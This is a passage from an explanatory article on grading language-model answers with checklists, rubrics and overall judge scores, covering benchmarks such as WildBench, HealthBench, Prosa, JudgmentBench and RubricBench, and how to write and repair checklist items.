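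Suppose an essay runs to only 1,100 words but satisfies the other five questions. Counting items gives it 5/6, or 0.83, regardless of its other qualities. A WildBench judge might give it an 8 because the writing is excellent, or a 5 because the statistics are invented. The judge can account for a problem that the checklist misses, but, as with any overall score, we can't see how much the missing 100 words counted.

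The difference matters when a developer tests training that targets a single requirement. If the share of essays that reach the requested length rises from 40% to 80%, counted items show that increase. A guided score might rise a little, or not at all if the longer essays are duller. WildBench's score is an overall score informed by a checklist, not a split score, although people often cite WildBench as an example of checklist evaluation.

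Lin and colleagues rescale each score S to (S − 5) × 2, so that a 5, which they consider borderline acceptable, becomes 0. A model's WB-Score is the average of its rescaled scores over all tasks. The leaderboard seems to multiply this average by ten, in which case GPT-4o's 65.3 corresponds to an average of about 8.3 on the judge's original scale. Lin and colleagues suggest that rescaling helps to tell models apart, but it increases random variation by the same factor as the differences between models, so those differences are no easier to distinguish from noise.

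WildBench's second metric, WB-Reward, compares answers in pairs, again with the checklist as a guide. A model earns 1 point if its answer is much better than a baseline model's, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse, and −1 if it is much worse. WB-Reward is the average over three baselines of different strength: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. With only a strong baseline, weak models would lose nearly every comparison and be hard to tell apart.

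Because judge models tend to prefer longer answers, WB-Reward can also count a slight win as a tie when the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the other. With K set to 500, a G20 essay 700 characters longer than the baseline's would score 0 if judged slightly better, but would still earn the full point if judged much better.

The authors chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with ratings from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. But the rule raised the correlation across all models only from 0.973 to 0.976. Arena's voters may themselves favor longer responses, so their ratings are a doubtful standard for setting a length correction.

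### How much the guide helped

Lin and colleagues removed the checklists from the judge's prompt and computed WB-Score again. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

This is weak evidence that the checklists help. The paper's correlations cover only 14 models, so a correlation of 0.925 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.98. The difference between the two correlations is less uncertain than this suggests, because both come from the same models, but the paper doesn't report a test of it. The main results also give WB-Score a correlation of 0.940 across all models instead of 0.925, a discrepancy almost as large as the effect of the checklist.

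The 14 models range from small open ones to GPT-4-Turbo, and a judge hardly needs a checklist to rank such different models roughly correctly. A checklist may be more useful for comparing two versions of one model, which the experiment didn't test. It might also help the judge notice missed requirements that Arena's voters overlook, which would not necessarily raise the correlation with their votes.

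### What WildBench found about SimPO

SimPO is a preference-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred kind. Its developers used it to tune the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The tuned model beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 mostly simple prompts, but ranked below it on WildBench.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | ArenaHard | WB-Reward | WB-Score |
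|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 20.6 | −14.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 60.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and to weaknesses in its judging prompt. More than half of AlpacaEval's tasks are requests for information, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. On WildBench, the tuned 8B model performed about as well as the 70B model on information-seeking and creative tasks but fell behind on the rest. The explanation about tasks is supported by ArenaHard, a benchmark dominated by coding, where the 70B model also scores higher even though WildBench's checklists aren't used.

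SimPO nevertheless improved the 8B model on all four metrics, and WildBench found the improvement in every task category. It measured this by averaging the overall scores within each category. The checklist items played no direct part, since WildBench doesn't count them.

A breakdown by task shows which tasks a model improved on, but not how its answers improved. Scores could rise in every category because the model reasons better, or because it writes in a style the judge prefers. Separate verdicts on items such as length, accuracy and the user's specific requests would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

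### HealthBench's weighted criteria

A missing poetic phrase in the G20 essay matters less than a missing warning in medical advice, but DRFR would count them equally. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians decide how much each item matters. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians developed its 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

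Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the part of HealthBench the paper uses describe something to avoid.

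The judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the score for the answer is

s = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ / (the sum of all positive wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the bad behavior. Dividing by the positive points gives a perfect answer a score of 1, however many criteria its conversation has. HealthBench then averages over conversations, so each one counts equally, unlike the instructions in DRFR.

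Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how their company's medical assistant did on one conversation. A clinician described a hemophilia patient with a large joint bleed and blood pressure that kept falling despite treatment.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
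| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **25 available** | | **−3** |

The answer scores −3/25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call the emergency team, it would have gained 10 points and avoided losing 10, for a score of 17/25, or 0.68. That one sentence would have raised the score by 0.8 because two of the four criteria cover nearly the same behavior. The physicians may have intended to count it twice, since the omission could kill the patient. But a developer who sees two criteria improve after training should check whether the model learned two separate behavior changes or a single one that both criteria reward.

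Researchers also treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to 0 before averaging. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, the official procedure limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If a model scores −0.6 on one conversation and 0.8 on another, the official procedure gives 0.1, and Ravichandran and colleagues' method gives 0.4. Raising each negative score to 0 hides how harmful the worst answers were, so it could also hide the benefit of training that made them less harmful.

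Each HealthBench criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The subscores for these groups can explain a low total. Agnoli and colleagues used the groups to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Among summaries whose criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% contained such a claim.

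### How OpenAI checked the grader

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared the model's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which suits cases where one verdict is much more common than the other. The F1 score for "met" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of times both GPT-4.1 and the physician mark a criterion as met, FP the number of times only GPT-4.1 does, and FN the number of times only the physician does. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met".

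Suppose physicians consider 80 of 100 criteria met. A grader that labels every criterion "met" is right 80% of the time, but its F1 score is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.709, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore matches a physician's verdicts about as well as another physician would, though its agreement is still far from perfect.

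The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% were written for one particular conversation, so the check doesn't include them. GPT-4.1 may be worse at judging those, for example when it has to decide whether a stated dose of clotting factor is specific enough.

Some newer medical benchmarks check their graders against physicians on the criteria written for each case. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians and the automatic grader applied the criteria to the same 50 cases. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 answers on every criterion, and their majority vote became the reference.

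The latter's standard for an acceptable grader is rather lenient. A grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. Smaller samples produce wider intervals, so a grader could pass more easily because the researchers tested it on fewer answers.

### HealthBench's successors in 2026

In HealthBench, an answer can make up for a missed emergency referral by earning enough points on other criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, uses thresholds to limit how much strengths can offset weaknesses.

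OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, focuses on questions from clinicians. It keeps the weighted criteria but deducts points for long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. Physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

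The system built by Cruz and Rey-Blanco's own company scored 62.7. They treat its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians as only suggestive, since the standard error of a score is about 2.3 points. Two details of the testing affected the score about as much as that lead. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader instead of GPT-5.4, the score rose to 65.9. In an earlier version, giving the model the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message added 5 to 6 points. In 22% of the cases, the user sends a follow-up, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet, and the criteria are written for a model that has seen both messages.

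By November 2026, the original HealthBench no longer separated models' scores enough for one group of evaluators. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, ran the same eight models on eight candidate benchmarks and dropped any on which the standard deviation of the models' scores was 4 points or less. The original HealthBench failed this test, while HealthBench Professional passed.

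A benchmark on which models score close together can still be used to compare training methods if the differences are large relative to the noise. The standard error on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases, is 2.3 points. If scores varied as much between HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, the standard error there would be about 0.7 points, and a difference of 3 points could be convincing.

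The HealthBench Professional results also show how much a total score can hide about the differences between two strong models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 overall and in every clinical specialty. But when the InclusionMed team grouped the criteria by what they assess, the point-weighted pass rates were more mixed.

| What the criteria assess | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
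| Medical accuracy | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Completeness | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| Clinical actionability | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| Medical safety | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Instruction following | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| Gathering and clarifying information | 71.7% | 74.2% |
| Communication | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Adapting to context and resources | 81.0% | 85.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led by more than 10 points on completeness and on advice that a clinician can act on, despite its lower overall score. The deduction for length probably explains part of this contrast, since it lowers the overall scores but doesn't affect these pass rates. Several of the smaller gaps may be noise, especially the one for context and resources, a category with at most 27 criteria. The two large gaps are less likely to be noise, and a hospital that wanted thorough answers and didn't mind reading more could reasonably choose Claude Opus 5.5.

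## Choosing between split scoring and one overall judgment

A checklist takes more work to write and judge than a single score, and the results described so far give developers only a weak reason to prefer it. FLASK's skill scores matched people's slightly better than its overall score did, and WildBench's judge did almost as well without its checklists. Several later studies compared split and overall judgments directly. Their results conflict, partly because some studies measured agreement among judges, some measured agreement with people, and some tested whether judges could detect a difference that the researchers had planted.

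### Agreement among judges in Prosa

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models on a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots. For each conversation, GPT-5.2 read answers from three strong models, including its own, and wrote about 13 yes/no items. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4) then gave every answer both an overall score from 1 to 10, following WildBench's method, and a verdict on each item. A model's DRFR is the share of items its answers satisfy.

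| | Overall score | Items counted | Items counted after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the same rank under the two judges that differed most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average correlation between two judges' rankings | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Item verdicts on which all three judges agreed | – | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| Average gap between neighbouring models, in points | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |
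| Gap between the top and bottom models, in points | 33.5 | 33.3 | 48.9 |

Counting items made the judges' rankings more consistent, even before filtering. With overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges preferred GPT-5.2. But the judges' overall scores already produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.986, so most mismatches must have been small shifts between models with similar scores. Two neighbours that swap places count as two mismatches.

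Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that splitting the judgment matters more than the choice of judge, so one cheap judge is enough. That seems right if the goal is to reproduce this ranking. But agreement among the three judges doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because they all worked from the same items. If GPT-5.2's items favor answers like its own, the judges will share that bias and still agree with one another. The researchers leave comparison with human judgments to future work.

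In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the wording of rubrics without seeing any human labels. Judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

### What Prosa's filters did

The developers of Prosa filtered the items in five steps. They removed

- trivial items, which all 16 models satisfied;
- impossible items, which all 16 models failed;
- "misaligned" items, which the two highest-scoring models failed and the lowest-scoring model satisfied;
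- unstable items, on which GPT-4.1 changed its verdict when it judged the same model's answers three times;
- conversations that had no items left.

For the first three filters, a majority of the three judges decided whether a model had satisfied an item. The filters removed 4,512 of the 12,920 items (34.9%) and 19 conversations.

Splitting alone did not widen the gap between neighbouring models, which was 2.22 points with counted items and 2.24 with overall scores. Filtering raised it to 3.26, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark now separates models better. But most of the increase comes from dividing by fewer items. Suppose one model satisfies 80 of 100 items and another satisfies 70, and both satisfy the same 35 trivial items. Without those items, the scores are 45/65 and 35/65, so the same ten-item difference becomes a gap of 15.4 points instead of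 10.

If the items removed from Prosa had not separated the models at all, dropping them would have multiplied every gap by 12,920/8,408, or 1.54. The observed factor was 1.47, so filtering seems to have discarded a little of the difference between models. The top and bottom models were about 4,300 satisfied items apart before filtering and about 4,110 apart after it. Removing unstable items may still have reduced the noise, but the wider gap is not evidence of that.

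The average gap is also a poor measure of how well a benchmark separates close competitors. The 15 gaps between 16 models add up to the difference between the top and bottom scores, so the average would be the same even if the 14 models in the middle were nearly tied. On the final leaderboard, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini are half a point apart.

The filter for misaligned items is partly circular, because the models' ranking determines which items count towards that ranking. An item that the two best models fail and the worst one satisfies may well be faulty, but it may also reveal a real weakness of strong models, such as ignoring length limits. A developer who splits scores to find losses that an overall score hides should read such items before deleting them.

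Filtering items can bring judges' scores closer to people's. Without using human labels, *CalibratedRubric* (2026) keeps only items on which several judges tend to agree. On legal answers that attorneys had also marked, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the attorneys rose from 0.604 to 0.743. As with HelpSteer2's filtering, some of this rise probably came from dropping the hardest items.

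### Splitting the same criteria

A judge with a checklist usually has two advantages over one that gives an overall score, because it considers one point at a time and is told what to look for. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated these advantages in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade 72 reports on the security of a computer system, 24 of them correct and 48 with a planted flaw. The judge received the same criteria as a yes/no checklist, a paragraph, or a set of 1-to-5 scales. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

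| Criteria | Checklist | Paragraph | 1-to-5 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written by a researcher | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve written by a model | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

With either set of criteria, the judge caught every flaw in all three formats. With the model's criteria, it also failed nearly every correct report, because those criteria required things that the task did not, such as advice on fixing the problems. The results depended heavily on the content of the criteria and hardly at all on whether they were split. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a verdict without giving any criteria, the judge passed every correct report, but it also passed every report that had missed a finding.

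Splitting did matter on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people had checked for invented claims. The judge accepted 75% of the faithful answers when given ten criteria in a paragraph, but only 41% when given the same ten as a checklist. An answer had to satisfy every item to pass, so one doubtful "no" failed it. If each of ten items wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and these errors are independent, the whole list rejects about 40% of them. DRFR is less fragile, since one wrong "no" out of ten lowers an answer's score by only a tenth.

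Results from law exams also suggest that giving the grader criteria matters more than scoring each criterion separately. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four US exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Having GPT-5 score each element of the rubric separately brought no further improvement.

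When a checklist beats an overall score, the improvement may come from the criteria rather than from scoring each one separately. A developer can test this by adding the checklist to the overall judge's instructions and rerunning the comparison.

### Using a checklist only when the judge is inconsistent

A judge may not need a checklist for easy cases. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues had eight judge models grade each case ten times without a checklist. They then used a checklist only where the ten verdicts were inconsistent.

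GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The basic prompt specified precise yes/no questions. Three variants specified half as many questions, one and a half times as many, or questions that anticipated the right answer. In the fifth method, GPT-4o criticized and revised its first draft, and in the sixth it used a prompt from earlier research.

The judge answered the checklist's questions and then gave its own overall verdict, as in WildBench, so the experiment doesn't show how well counting the checklist answers would have worked.

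On LLMBar, a dataset of 885 pairs of answers, the judge had to pick the better answer in each pair. Selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method of writing checklists, while chance alone would produce two or three. All 20 involved just four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B showed a difference with all six methods, Qwen2.5 7B with five, and Qwen2.5 32B with three. No method was consistently the best.

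On InFoBench, where the judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. The choice of checklist still seemed to matter, since every judge had both its best and its worst result with a checklist.

The evidence doesn't yet show that checklists help with comparisons but not with ratings. The InFoBench test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it covers only 250 answers and its experts' overall ratings correlated at just 0.353 on the Easy Set and 0.519 on the Hard Set. The human judgments for LLMBar are much more reliable, with over 90% agreement between annotators.

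Furuhashi and colleagues also examined checklists that had moved the scores of one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, away from the human scores. They removed the items one at a time, and about 40% of the removals brought the judge's scores closer to the human ones. Most of the changes were small, and random variation alone could make up to half of all removals look helpful, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of the items were bad. When the researchers read the items that seemed to do the most harm, they considered more than 85% of them usable.

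Another study of the same 250 InFoBench answers seems to favor overall scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used Kendall's tau to measure how closely a judge's ordering of answers matched people's. Tau runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With GPT-4o as judge, it was 0.536 for overall ratings and 0.167 for yes/no questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.470 and 0.166.

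These figures are surprising, because InFoBench's experts agreed with one another much more on yes/no questions than on overall ratings. Ties may explain part of the difference. People's yes/no verdicts give many answers the same score, whereas the judge's scores rarely tie because Huynh and colleagues computed them from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". Tau then stays below 1 even if the judge correctly orders every pair that people didn't tie. Still, better agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a judge model will agree with them.

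### Attorneys' choices and their rubric scores

The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did much better with simple comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause, at three levels of quality. Its instructions for each answer set the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

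On each task, an attorney either scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, or picked the better answer in each of three pairs. The 51 attorneys made 1,539 rubric evaluations and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Picking the better answer | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the attorneys' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
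| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it was for a single attorney. For each task, about 17 attorneys compared any two levels. If each is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling improves accuracy much less when each judgment is right only 54% of the time. For individual judgments, comparisons still had a substantial advantage of 12.7 percentage points.

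Much of this advantage may come from length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the attorneys then judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before.

A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q. It assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions changed nothing but length:

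50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original preference above 50% is associated with length. If the answers had been equally long, the attorneys would have preferred the excellent one 57% of the time. This is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may not be bias, because a longer answer has room for more analysis.

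Nagl raises two further objections. Every quality rose or fell together from one level to the next, and nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. The first objection matters most to someone looking for hidden improvements, because a general impression is enough to identify an answer that is better in all six ways. The attorneys never had to notice that an answer had become more complete but less precise. Nagl points out that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics capture this.

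Yang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by testing GPT-5.4 on answers with mixed levels, such as excellent precision but only intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 58% of comparisons, and in 45% when given rubrics. But the test involved no human judges. One answer in each pair still had a higher average level, and the test measured only whether GPT-5.4 could pick that answer, not whether it could tell which qualities had improved.

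The objection to the rubrics also has some support in the data. In about three-quarters of the comparisons between two quality levels, both answers earned the same points on an item. An excellent answer earned more points than a good one 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. Most of the items that Yang and colleagues examined more closely concerned completeness, so an answer could score well by mentioning every required point, even if its analysis was shallow. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap.

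The attorneys' two tasks also differed in whether answers were judged together. Those who made comparisons judged two answers together and gave one verdict, while those with rubrics scored one answer at a time and gave many separate verdicts. *CriterAlign* (2026) separates these differences for judge models that predict which of two coding answers people will prefer. An overall comparison was right 60.4% of the time. Scoring each answer separately on a set of criteria reached 55.0% at best, but comparing the two answers on each criterion reached 61.8%. The problem seems to have been scoring answers separately rather than splitting the judgment.

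This fits with *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), in which judge models disagreed far less about which of two answers was better than about scores from 0 to 5. But comparisons introduce a new source of error, since a judge's choice can depend on which answer it sees first. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

A judge with a reference answer can split either the reference or the answer it is grading into separate claims. Suppose the reference covers both the passage and the ratification of the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, and a model's answer gives only the date of ratification. If the judge splits the model's answer, it finds one claim, confirms it against the reference and may call the answer fully supported. Splitting the reference instead makes the judge look for both facts, so it finds that the passage is missing.

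*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested both approaches, their combination, and an overall judgment guided by a short rubric. With each method, the judge ended by labelling the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The table shows how often it chose the right label on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Half of the answers were copies of the reference, and the rest contained only half of its content.

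| Judge | Splits the answer | Overall judgment | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer was worse than not splitting. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. The prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness, but in a smaller test, a version that did still did worse than the overall judgment. Splitting the reference used about 28% more text than the overall judgment, so it costs moderately more. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, the overall judgment was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting made almost no difference.

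Splitting the answer worked better for finding false claims. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, all four judges Zhang tested were slightly more accurate when they split the answer than when they judged it as a whole. The difference was statistically significant for two of them, at about 3 percentage points.

The ranking of these methods depends on what counts as a good answer. Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by leaving out half of the reference's content, and splitting the reference checks for almost exactly that kind of omission. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, using a looser standard under which the incomplete answer about the 13th Amendment was fully supported. The order reversed on these labels, with judges that split the answer getting 54 or 55 right and those that split the reference getting 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and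 rest on one person's labels, but they show how a judge can score lower for flagging an omission that the standard allows.

A checklist written from a prompt works much like a split reference. It lists what the answer should contain, so a missing requirement gets a "no", but it may have no item that covers a false statement the model added. The checklist for the G20 essay had this weakness. To catch both kinds of error, a developer has to check the answer against the requirements and its claims against a reliable source.

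### When to split

A developer who only wants to know which of two models gives better answers should usually start with overall comparisons, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and checking whether length affects its choices. The judge should receive good criteria and, if possible, a reference answer. Splitting the score is worth the extra work if it changes the conclusion or explains it.

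Split scoring makes more sense when training has a specific target, such as respecting length limits, because an overall score may predict people's preferences better and still miss a change in the targeted behavior. An item about length only has to be right about whether the answer stayed within the limit, so agreement with people's preferences is the wrong test for it.

Some qualities don't break down into separate requirements. A legal argument can mention every relevant case and fail to persuade, and a story can contain every requested element and still be dull. For these qualities, the results from CriterAlign suggest a compromise in which the judge sees both answers and decides which is more persuasive, then separately which is more accurate, and so on. This keeps the ease of a comparison and shows which qualities improved.

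Requiring an answer to satisfy every item makes sense only for a few essential requirements that a judge can check reliably. With ten or more items, even careful judges will reject many good answers by mistake.

An overall judgment is often worth collecting as well, because it can reveal problems that no item covers, as the expert testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. The separate verdicts need not cost much. Prosa's judges decide all of a conversation's items in one pass, and grading a new model on the whole benchmark with Gemini 3 Flash costs about $2.10.

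## Writing the checklist items and removing bad ones

The quality of the items can matter more than whether a checklist is used. When Asgari and colleagues used items written by a model, the judge marked almost every correct security report as failing, because the items included requirements that the task did not. Experts generally write better items, but they take longer, and their lists also have faults.

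### Repairing a first draft

Suppose a user writes: "Plan a morning walking tour of Lisbon for my grandparents, who are in their eighties. Include five stops with one sentence about each, stay under 200 words, and finish somewhere they can have lunch."

Some requirements in a prompt are explicit and others are implied. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which implicitly requires rest breaks and accessible routes. A hurried checklist writer might include these items but miss others, such as a stop for lunch.

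| First draft | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Are there five stops with one sentence about each? | Compound | Are there exactly five stops? Does each stop have exactly one sentence? |
| Is the tour suitable for people in their eighties? | Vague | Is there a place to sit and rest along the way? Does the route avoid steep climbs? |
| Is the answer under 200 words? | None | Keep it. |
| Does the answer respect the length limit? | Duplicate | Delete it. |
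| – | Missing requirement | Is the last stop somewhere that serves lunch? |

The repaired list has six items and scores the same answers differently. An answer whose only fault is its 250-word length gets 2/4 on the first draft, because two items penalize length, and 5/6 on the repaired list. An otherwise perfect tour that ends at a viewpoint with no food gets 4/4 on the first draft and 5/6 on the repaired list.

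The compound item could also hide an improvement. If a model learns in training to write one sentence per stop but still lists six stops, the verdict stays "no".

Splitting can go too far, though. If each stop's sentence had its own item, the list would have ten items, and half of the score would depend on counting sentences.

The judge may still be unable to check the item about steep climbs without knowing which of Lisbon's streets are steep, so the writer could provide a list of them. Changing the item to "Does the answer say that the route is flat?" would make it easy to check, but a model could satisfy it with a false claim.

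### Nine types of fault

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such problems into nine types, together called RIFT. They developed the list from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The examples below apply these types to the Lisbon prompt.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the tour suitable?" |
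| Ungrounded verification | An item about steep climbs, with no information about the streets |
| Non-atomic | One item for both the number of stops and the sentences |
| Missing criteria | No item about lunch |
| Rigid | "Does the tour start at 9 a.m.?" |
| Redundant | Two items about length |
| Hackable | "Does the answer mention accessibility at least three times?" |
| Misaligned | "Does the answer recommend a hotel?" |
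| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for the word limit and one for avoiding steep climbs |

An item is redundant if deleting it would change only how many points a behavior is worth. Related items aren't always redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but it can compile and still fail them, so both checks are useful.

Aich and colleagues also tested whether software can identify these faults. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and planted one type of fault at a time in about half of the criteria. A simple classifier, using 17 measurements of each rubric, identified the planted fault 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the task and the rubric, was right 57% of the time and recognized 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The comparison favors the classifier because it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original,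 and someone checking a new checklist has no clean original. Still, Claude's many false alarms suggest that a person should review the faults a model reports in a checklist before acting on them.

Merging criteria raised their average relevance to the task, since a compound criterion touches on more of it. A developer who selected items for relevance alone would therefore tend to choose compound ones, even though compounding is a fault.

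Some of the expert-written rubrics may also have weighted their criteria badly. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights Aich and colleagues could assess, criteria judged less essential tended to carry more points. GPT-5.5 made these judgments by playing a panel of five expert personas. On average, the rubrics' weights agreed only weakly with the panel, so some of the 10 reversals may be due to chance.

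### Items written by people and by models

RubricBench uses 1,147 pairs of answers to test whether a judge with a checklist picks the answer that people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote checklist items for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only items that reflected a consensus. Most of the final lists have four to six items.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven judge models with no checklist, with a checklist each model wrote itself, and with the human-written one. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

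| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human checklists than with their own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard ones, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. These hard pairs also help explain why DeepSeek scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

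Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written items per prompt, but stayed near 57% with checklists it wrote itself, no matter how many it sampled.

The models often missed requirements that a prompt only implied. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written items required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's items checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. The problem was worst on safety prompts, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own items and 91.3% with the human-written ones, which specified when to refuse.

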